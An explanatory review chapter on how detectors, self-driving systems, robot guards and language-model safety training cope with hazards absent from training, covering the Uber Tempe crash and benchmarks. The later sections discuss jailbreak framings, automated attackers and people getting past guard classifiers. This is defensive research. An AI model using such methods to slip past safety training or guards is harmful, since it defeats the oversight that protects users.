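*Danger theory* holds that immune cells respond to signs of damage rather than to foreignness. *Dendritic Cells for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes an algorithm based on dendritic cells, the part of the innate immune system that combines such signs and alerts other cells. The version in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* (Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin, 2013) has three types of signal: confident signs of an attack, possible signs of danger, and signs that all is well. If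 their weights are 2, 1 and −2 and their values are 3, 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, which indicates danger. Each artificial cell also records which programs were running at the time, and the algorithm flags those that repeatedly coincide with danger.

The designers set the weights and sort the measurements into the three types in advance, so the detector's structure is almost entirely innate. It also comes closer than the other detectors to recognising hazards, because an unfamiliar program doesn't raise an alarm unless something seems to be going wrong. Gu and colleagues report high accuracy on scans and a botnet program. But the detector can work only if someone reduces hundreds of measurements to a few meaningful signals and a new attack affects at least one of them.

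Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a set of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries, because each artificial cell applies the same weights. So it can't, for instance, treat both a surge and an unusual silence in one signal as dangerous. They judged its use on complex problems "highly limited".

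The immune-system metaphor is still in use. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026) describes a browser defence with innate and adaptive parts and tests it on eight scenarios. Only two of the scenarios are harmless controls, which is far too few to measure a false alarm rate.

### Rare hazards and harmless novelties

A low false alarm rate matters because most inputs are harmless. Suppose a detector checks a million inputs, 100 of them hazards, and has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It catches 99 hazards and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 inputs, which is 9,999, so only about one alarm in 102 is real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. A second, equally good detector that rechecked every alarm would leave 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. This is unlikely for two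 novelty detectors, because they are likely to make mistakes on the same unusual inputs.

This also explains why a detector with an excellent AUC can be nearly useless. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested detectors that search records of computer activity for the few processes involved in an attack. On one data set, their AUCs ranged from 0.868 to 0.997, but their average precision was at most 0.062. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds.

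More accurate novelty detection would not remove these false alarms, because a harmless new program really is unfamiliar. It also would not catch an attack that looks ordinary. Zaro's two anomaly detectors caught none of the password guessing, perhaps because a failed login looks much like any other. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) makes a related point about detectors that supposedly find *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The flaw is new, but the attacker's behaviour may be familiar. Such detectors often flag unusual behaviour, whether or not it involves a new flaw.

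Security teams can investigate some alarms before acting on them, but a car that flags an unfamiliar shape on the road may have only a second to decide whether to brake.

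## Vehicles and robots facing objects absent from training

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. At the time, Uber's test cars had a built-in one-second delay before emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. The car hit her at 39 mph.

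The software gave every object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label largely determined where the software expected the object to go. It usually expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and "other" objects to stay where they were. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the labels and predictions changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
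|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

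The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had to start again with no record of her movement. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

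This was a known hazard in a new but ordinary setting. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, though signs prohibited crossing there. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch in one day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second pause began. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The human operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had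 time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The labels mattered because, by a rough calculation, a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have been early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her. Police estimated that the road surface allowed braking at 0.92 g, which could stop a car from 43 mph in about 20 metres if the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

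### Detecting obstacles without naming them

*Geometric obstacle detection* treats anything solid in the vehicle's way as an obstacle, without needing a label for it. The Tempe car already had a suitable sensor, a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so it has hit something 30 metres away. Software can estimate the road surface from the lowest reflections and then look for reflections above it.

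*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind to check that a patch of road was empty. A patch passed if fewer than five lidar reflections came from more than 15 centimetres above the ground. A patch containing a moose, a kangaroo or a woman with a bicycle would fail. Lidar also measures distance directly, so a hopping kangaroo wouldn't distort the result as it did with Volvo's software. But the test would pass a patch with a live cable lying flat on it and fail one with a harmless cardboard box.

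Uber's software had a geometric rule that counted even an "other" object as an obstacle if it was directly in the car's path. The rule was of little use with someone walking into the path from the side, because the software treated such objects as stationary. The software lacked the assumption that an object remains the same object when its label changes, which is close to the "enduring individuals" on Marcus's list of innate structures. With that assumption, two lidar positions half a second apart would have given a walking speed and direction over four seconds before impact.

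A system that relied only on geometry would brake for every pedestrian who walked up to the kerb intending to stop there, if it extended everyone's movement in a straight line. Recognising that an object is a pedestrian helps the system predict when it will wait. Geometry and classification therefore work better together, provided that a wrong or changing label doesn't make the system discard what it has already measured about the object's position and movement.

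Uber's later changes followed this approach. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and the company removed the one-second pause. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber had previously disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. However, this was Uber's own simulation of an accident whose cause it already knew, so it doesn't show that the software would handle a new unusual situation.

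A system could also avoid objects it can't identify by steering back towards familiar views. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, tried this with a simulated car. A network learned to compress and rebuild images from ordinary driving, and it rebuilt unfamiliar images badly. The average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones served as a novelty score. The emergency program worked as follows:

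1. It extended the recent trend in the score a short way into the future.
2. If the predicted scores exceeded a threshold, it took control from the normal driving policy.
3. It chose an action and measured how quickly the score then rose or fell.
4. It used all the results so far to choose the next action, looking for the one that would reduce the score fastest or at least slow its rise.

The program uses the score's rate of change because the score may rise whatever the car does. For example, when the car approaches an obstacle it can't steer around, braking can only slow the rise. The car computed a response in under two seconds and avoided objects absent from its training. It did so without recognising them as hazards, so it would also steer away from harmless unfamiliar objects.

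### Inserting hazards into real scenes

Developers now hope that large pretrained models will make such special rules unnecessary. They build a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) by taking a network trained on images and text and training it to output movements. A *world-action model* (WAM) starts from a network that generates video. In principle, pretraining gives a driving model of either type knowledge about people, animals and moving objects that its driving data lacks.

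Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether this knowledge affects driving in an emergency. They took 3,228 real scenes from the NAVSIM driving dataset and 1,045 from one published by NVIDIA, all with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the moving car's front bumper would be after 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the model's plan had to come from the object.

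Each model planned the next four seconds twice, once with the original images and once with the edited ones. The researchers then checked whether each plan avoided the inserted object. If 3% of the original plans happened to miss it and 20% of the new plans did, the model's safety gain was 17 percentage points. On the NAVSIM scenes, a safe plan also had to stay on the road.

The required braking was often moderate. A car at speed *v* that will reach an object in *t* seconds is *vt* away, so it can stop in time with a steady deceleration of *v*/(2*t*). At 40 km/h and two seconds, this is 2.8 metres per second squared, about a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. These are the gains at two seconds, in percentage points:

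| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 (VLA) | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 (VLA) | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA (VLA) | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive (VLA) | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
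| DriveWAM (WAM) | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (WAM) | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The lowest rate of unsafe plans was 62%, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in an NVIDIA scene. Some models barely reacted. When the researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, 35% of AutoVLA's plans changed by an average of less than five centimetres. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models probably did worse on NAVSIM partly because its cameras and timing differ from those they trained with.

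The poor results probably weren't caused by the inserted objects looking fake. A standard object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the images, and the three models that use a single image also did badly with real stationary vehicles. With 1.5 seconds left before a collision, at most 1% of those models' plans were safe, although braking at 3 metres per second squared would have been enough. Unavoidable collisions occurred only when half a second was left, and leaving them out changed the gains by at most 0.2 points, so they don't explain the results either.

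These are all known hazards, since any large driving dataset contains pedestrians and parked cars. The new element is an object straight ahead at close range, a situation careful drivers rarely allow. The test covers only this situation and evaluates only one plan. A real car keeps replanning as it moves, so it might still brake under a later plan that the test doesn't include.

### Naming a hazard and driving on

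The Alpamayo models generate a short piece of reasoning before they produce a path, so recognition can be assessed separately from response. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the vast majority of the reasoning outputs mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of the paths still ended in a collision.

When the inserted pedestrian was standing still, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning correctly described the pedestrian as stationary in 60% of cases, and Alpamayo 2's in 56%. But Alpamayo 1.5 braked much harder, ending its plan on average 13 km/h slower than in the original scene, compared with 7.7 km/h for Alpamayo 2. This probably explains why Alpamayo 1.5's safety gain was more than twice as large.

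With inserted cars, the errors began earlier, in the models' descriptions of the scene. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 usually wrote that it should keep its distance, which works behind moving traffic but not behind a parked car. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat vehicles ahead as moving by default.

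Theodoridis and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately. With two seconds to go, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. None of the substitute instructions changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points. The written reasoning evidently only weakly influences the part of the model that chooses the path, so it could easily mislead a developer who reads it to check whether a car is safe.

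More training on ordinary driving may make the problem worse. ReCogDrive's developers released a copy of the model from each of its three training stages. At speeds below 20 km/h, with a stationary car two seconds ahead, the safety gain was 10.4 points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. Over the same stages, the model's score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. As with the simulated quadcopters, performance on familiar tasks was a poor guide to safety. The first two copies produce their paths in different ways, so training may not account for the whole drop in safety gain between them.

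### Teaching a model to brake

The researchers then tried to teach ReCogDrive to react. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it can strengthen only actions that a model already produces. The model generated 32 paths for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe path that training would have reinforced.

They therefore calculated the correct paths themselves. Each path followed the driver's original route but slowed steadily to a stop one metre before the object. A car travelling at speed *v*, with *s* metres left to the stopping point, must decelerate at *v*²/(2*s*), which the researchers capped at 8 metres per second squared. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from the stopping point, would brake at 5 metres per second squared.

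The training set contained 11,742 hazardous scenes with pedestrians and cars, and an equal number of harmless scenes in which the same objects appeared well clear of the car's route. Without the harmless scenes, the model could have learned to brake at any sign of editing. The researchers also mixed in unedited scenes to preserve its normal driving.

Training changed only the *action head*, which turns the model's internal representation into a path. The *backbone*, the large pretrained part that processes images and text, stayed frozen. Training took just 276 updates.

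| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars, safety gain | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Inserted animals, safety gain | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles, share of safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The researchers placed a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep in 291 scenes. None of these animals had appeared in the braking lessons, so they were a new kind of hazard relative to those lessons. For the test with real vehicles, they picked 308 scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle a few metres ahead and changed only the speed data, so that the model's own car appeared to be about to hit it. The lessons had included stationary cars, so this result shows that the braking carried over from edited images to real ones, but not that it extended to another kind of hazard.

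Since the backbone didn't change, its output must already have included information about whether something blocked the road, even when the obstacle was a camel. The action head had not learned to use that information. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that, because unusual situations are endless but call for only a few responses, such as emergency braking, developers could teach those responses directly and rely on the backbone to recognise when to use them.

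This is good evidence for learned generalisation built on inherited weights, but it doesn't show where the backbone's information came from. The backbone's general pretraining almost certainly included pictures of cows and horses, and its developers had also trained it on driving scenes before the action head was added. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with a backbone that lacked either kind of training. Given all the backbone's training data, a cow in the road may be a known hazard in a new setting.

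The result also doesn't show that the backbone represents danger. In the lessons, the correct response was to brake for every inserted object in the car's path and for none beside it. The model may therefore have learned to brake whenever something large is in the way, which would be a learned version of the geometric rule. That would be useful for a fallen tree or a kangaroo, but the test included no harmless objects in the road, such as a drifting plastic bag, and no flat, deadly ones, such as the power cable. Retraining did not make the model overcautious in general, since it planned a much shorter path than before in only 0.9% of cases in the original scenes.

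### A separate guard for robots

Researchers have also tested household robots with unfamiliar objects, though not always with unfamiliar dangers. In *HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), simulated agents had to rescue belongings from fires, floods and strong winds. One test used types of belongings that were absent from training. An agent that planned with tree search saved 69.6% of the new objects' value from fires, compared with 59.2% in the ordinary test. But the researchers used more powerful vision software for the new objects, so the comparison shows little about the agent's own ability to generalise. The new objects were also things to save, while the fires were of a familiar kind and by default couldn't hurt the agent.

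For a home robot, the danger often lies in how objects are arranged. It may recognise everything on a desk and still cause an accident by moving the wrong item. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvTrap* that five robot-control models identified the right object every time in a simulated test, yet caused a hazardous outcome in 83% of dangerous layouts on average. Given a picture and the robot's instruction, human volunteers told safe scenes from dangerous ones with 96% accuracy.

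The researchers added a guard model, a vision-language model with eight billion weights fine-tuned on labelled examples. It receives the camera image and a description of the robot's next action, and predicts whether the result will be harmful. If it predicts harm, the system blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. Each check takes about a sixth of a second.

To test the guard on hazards from outside its own training scheme, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 devise new ones without access to their categories or data. They kept two of these hazards and froze the guard before testing it. These are the averages for the three control models that took part in all the tests:

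| Hazards | Hazardous outcomes without guard | Hazardous outcomes with guard |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 85% | 8% |
| Benchmark scenarios held out of the guard's training | – | 9% |
| Independently generated | 84% | 24% |

The guard's performance dropped very little on held-out scenarios of familiar types, but it missed about three times as many of the independent hazards. It still prevented most of the harm. However, the evidence is thin because the 120 trials with the guard repeated only two tasks, one of which involved a mechanism that the guard had trained on. The trials therefore test, at most, new kinds of hazard that resemble old ones.

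The guard also made the robots less useful, reducing their success rate on safe versions of the two new tasks from 63% to 56%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common hazards are. If a robot carries out 10,000 tasks and one in 100 is dangerous, then at these rates the guard would prevent 60 of about 84 accidents but cause about 740 otherwise successful tasks to fail. That is roughly 12 failures for each accident prevented, which is worthwhile for accidents as serious as a fire but not for minor ones such as a dropped spoon.

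On physical robots, the guard reduced hazardous outcomes from 82% to 20% across seven familiar types of hazard, and the success rate in safe scenes hardly changed. The guard was weakest when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, where 35% to 50% of attempts still ended in a hazardous outcome. Because the researchers measured success only in safe scenes, the results don't show how often a robot completed a dangerous task safely after the guard intervened.

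Much of the guard's knowledge seems to have come from pretraining. The same model, prompted to reason about safety but not fine-tuned, allowed hazardous outcomes in 20% of the benchmark's dangerous scenes, compared with 7% for the fine-tuned guard. But robots completed only 67% of safe tasks with the prompted model, compared with 82% with the fine-tuned guard. A control model trained to behave defensively, with no guard, caused hazardous outcomes in 49% of dangerous scenes and completed just 38% of safe tasks. This supports keeping safety separate from the task, as Grbic and Risi did with their instinct network.

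### What accident records can and cannot show

Accident records include hazards that researchers may not have thought to include in tests like these. Uber gave the NTSB a list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. In one, the test car struck a cycle-lane bollard that had been bent into its path. A single record like this proves that a failure can happen, and a detailed one like the Tempe investigation can show why.

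A list of crashes can't show how often failures happen without the distance driven, which the NTSB's list doesn't include. Thirty-seven incidents in 500,000 miles would be 74 per million miles, while the same number in 5 million miles would be 7.4. For unusual hazards, mileage isn't enough. Measuring how well a car handles animals on the road, for example, requires knowing how many it met, including those it avoided without anyone recording it. Other failures are missing from crash lists because a human operator took over in time.

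A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If crashes of a certain kind happen independently with probability *p* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/*N*. A fleet that has driven a million miles without hitting a pedestrian could therefore have a true rate of almost three per million miles. None of Uber's 37 earlier incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

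Inserting hazards into recorded scenes avoids this problem because researchers know exactly how many hazards each model faced. But it can't show how often a real car will encounter a hazard such as a camel.

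## Language models tested on harms left out of safety training

In research on language models, an "unseen" harm is nearly always one that the safety training left out. Researchers can't be sure that the harm was also absent from pretraining, because they control only the safety training that follows it. In driving tests, by contrast, they can add a camel to a scene and know that the car's braking training included no camels.

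In *refusal training*, the most common kind of safety training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with short refusals. They add ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A guard model, which screens another model's inputs or outputs, usually learns from labelled examples too, so both methods may fail on anything the examples don't cover.

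### Choosing what to leave out

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, divide a request into its goal, which is what the person wants, and its framing, which is how the person presents it. In their account, a model complies when

*w*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*

The term *r* − *b* gives the reward minus the penalty of carrying out the goal for each consideration. The framing *F* sets the weights *w*, and *U* is a threshold the model has learned. Suppose a goal scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for safety, and *U* is 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is −1, which is below *U*, so the model refuses. A framing that changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the total to 0.6, which is above *U*, so the model complies even though the request is just as harmful. This account of the decision is theoretical, but it helps to explain what different held-out tests examine.

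| Left out of training | What changes in the test | Usual grade of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| A topic of harm | The goal | New kind of hazard |
| A style of request | The framing | Known hazard in a new setting |
| A whole data set | Wording, format and often the goal | Mixed |
| Everything after a certain date | Whatever people have since invented | Mixed |

Training on attacks from before a cutoff date and testing on later ones comes closest to real use, since attackers keep inventing new methods. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Piet and others in which detectors got worse as new attacks appeared. As with malware, the test is fair only if the model's pretraining also stopped before the cutoff date. None of these tests can easily include a hazard unlike any in training, because a harm that researchers can write down has usually appeared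 in text before.

### What refusal training learns

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights to refuse. Their larger training set had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four styles of request that were absent from the training. They compared refusal training with their own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, which works as follows:

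1. The researchers add written guidelines to each harmful request. The guidelines ask for step-by-step reasoning, regular reflection on that reasoning, a safety score between 0 and 1, and a final answer that follows from the score.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produces the reasoning and the answer.
3. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and a guard model checks that the answer is a refusal. The researchers discard examples that fail either check.
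4. They remove the guidelines from the request and fine-tune the model to produce the reasoning and refusal without them.

The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful answers.

| Requests | Refusal training, 8B | Reasoning training, 8B | Refusal training, 70B | Reasoning training, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| First unseen style | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
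| Second unseen style | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Third unseen style | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Fourth unseen style | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| Average of the unseen styles | 61 | 16 | 69 | 15 |

Reasoning training reduced harmful answers to the unseen styles by about 45 points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger one. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 46.3 and 54.8.

Refusal training worked almost perfectly on plain requests and badly on the same sort of request in an unfamiliar style. Wang and colleagues conclude that it teaches superficial shortcuts. As evidence, they plotted the models' internal representations. The plain harmful requests formed a group of their own, but those in unseen styles were mixed in with harmless requests. They relate this to a standard result from learning theory:

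*test error* ≤ *training error* + *d* + *λ*

Here *d* measures how differently the model represents the training and test requests, and *λ* is the error that no available rule could remove. If the training error is 3% and *d* is 60%, the formula guarantees only that the test error is at most 63% plus *λ*. The error could be lower, so the plots are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

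More refusal data didn't reliably help. After training on the smaller set, which had 800 harmful requests, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 31.5% of requests in the first unseen style. After training on the larger set, it did so for 45.5%, and it also did worse on two of the other three styles. However, harmful requests made up about 24% of the smaller set and about 14% of the larger one, so the extra helpful examples may have made the model more compliant.

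Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-trained models already had the knowledge they needed. When they drew 64 answers from the 8B model and kept the safest, harmful results for the first style fell from 45.5% to 5%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that refuses only one time in 20 would refuse at least once in 64 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The result shows that the model could refuse, but a user normally gets only one answer.

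*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested models that reason before they answer. After a model had given a harmful answer, the researchers showed it the request and its own reasoning again and asked it to check for risks. Models could then recommend refusing. But the instruction to check for risks is itself a hint, and a model given that hint might also recommend refusing harmless requests.

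Reasoning can also fail to affect the answer, as it did with NVIDIA's driving models. Wang and colleagues trained one version to reason without reflection or a safety score, and it gave harmful answers to 30% of requests in the first style, hardly better than refusal training with the same small data set. Adding reflection and a score reduced this to 11%, but in one example the model gave its own draft the lowest possible safety score and then produced a harmful answer anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% only when the training examples also linked the final answer explicitly to the score, which suggests that recognition and response had to be trained together.

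The guard model that selected the training examples also scored the tests, so the trained models may partly have learned what that guard accepts. On a fifth unseen style, the 8B model still gave harmful answers 68% of the time after reasoning training, and the 70B model 58%. The researchers reduced these rates to 14% and 4% by adding a guideline when the models were used, but they wrote it after studying the successful attacks, so the style was no longer unseen to them. Two earlier methods that act directly on a model's internal representations did better than reasoning training on the third and fourth styles. The guidelines in these experiments describe how to reason rather than what is harmful or why, so the method is narrower than training on explained values.

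### Training on the model's own answers

Shortcuts may also result from learning to copy fixed answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two identical copies of a model. The student receives a harmful request in a disguised form and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays frozen, receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer. Training then reduces

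log *p*(student) − log *p*(teacher)

for each word or piece of a word. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the difference is log 50, or about 3.9, which is a strong signal to stop using that word there. Because the student writes new answers throughout training, it gets corrections for the mistakes it currently makes.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on others. An automated attacker that had trained against each model could make 40 attempts per request. It succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the original models and at most 1.2% after the new training. Against models that had learned to copy fixed refusals, its success rates were 17%, 12% and 0%, according to an appendix. The abstract and main text give different figures for this comparison, but the new method performs better overall in all of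 them.

Fixed refusals almost ruined the model with the 0% figure, cutting its score on a mathematics test from 91% to 7%. A model with so little ability left can hardly do harm. With the new method, the same model scored 88%, but another model fell from 81% to 59%. A safety figure therefore means little without a test of the model's other abilities. The harmful requests were also of familiar kinds, and only the attacker was new.

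### Guard models on newly written prompts

A guard model can perform well on published test prompts but misclassify most new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

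The sample is small, but chance can't explain a fall of that size, since the margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 points either way. A more serious problem is that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through gets a much higher score on the public group. The last two columns below are estimates that correct for this by assuming each guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both groups.

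| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three strongest guards got much worse at catching harmful prompts, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the missing harmless prompts. Young suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either group and flagged about a third of the harmless ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall. It and one other guard also sometimes answered harmful prompts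 instead of classifying them.

It is also hard to decide which prompts count as harmful. The new prompts were much less explicit than the public ones. One published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people ask for honest reasons, so a guard that lets it through may be right. Young's annotators nearly always agreed on the labels, but they may have agreed because they knew what the prompts were for. Young also designed the prompts around weaknesses that the guards were expected to have, so 30% is not an estimate of how many real attacks Qwen3Guard would catch.

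Young suggests that some guard models may have been trained on the public test prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that performance can drop even when no test prompt was in the training data. Fomin built simple classifiers on the internal representations of language models, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. The gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across four language models.

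The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the collections contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified the collection, such as the layout of an email, also indicated whether the prompt was harmful. Fomin could identify a prompt's collection from the model's representations with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin then looked for unreliable features by leaving out each collection in turn and checking how much of each feature's weight remained. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one collection is left out, it retains only 15% of its weight, and its usefulness depends largely on that collection. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this sort.

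Several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap. Shortcuts may not account for all of it, because a left-out collection can also contain a different type of attack. But the result explains how a guard could do very well on every public benchmark without having learned much about harm.

### A perfect score followed by zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger failure. A classifier from the security company Protect AI scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

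A change of task is a better explanation. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the classifier as a detector of *prompt injections*, which are instructions that someone inserts to manipulate a model. The card also warns that the classifier does not detect *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 plainly worded harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmful requests contain no inserted instructions, so a prompt injection detector would not be expected to flag them, and its failure to do so is not evidence that it memorised its training examples.

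The classifier caught none of the harmful requests but also flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so it treated nearly everything in the benchmark as outside its task. Memorising the 50 prompts can't easily explain its perfect score, since they were private and newly generated, but they may have resembled attacks in its training data, as Neves and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts also included some jailbreaks, which the classifier caught despite the warning on its card, so the boundary between the two tasks isn't entirely clear. A fairer test of memorisation would use new prompt injections in unfamiliar wording.

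The zero also depends on where the classifier's alarm threshold was set. The score is F1. If *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of attacks caught, then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. So if Neves and colleagues had chosen the best threshold for every detector, as their table implies, none could have scored below 0.667. Their own system, GuardNet, scored 0.714 on this benchmark, only 0.047 above the score for flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

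### Guards trained from written rules

Developers can generate their own training examples instead of relying on attacks other people have collected. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language describing which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Language models used the rules to generate many examples of both kinds, in different languages and styles. The researchers then trained one guard on inputs and another on outputs. The guards learn only from the examples, so the rules shape what they learn but are not fixed rules the system must obey.

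In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the guards reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. People had earlier spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one method that worked on most of the forbidden questions, but that prototype refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a general method.

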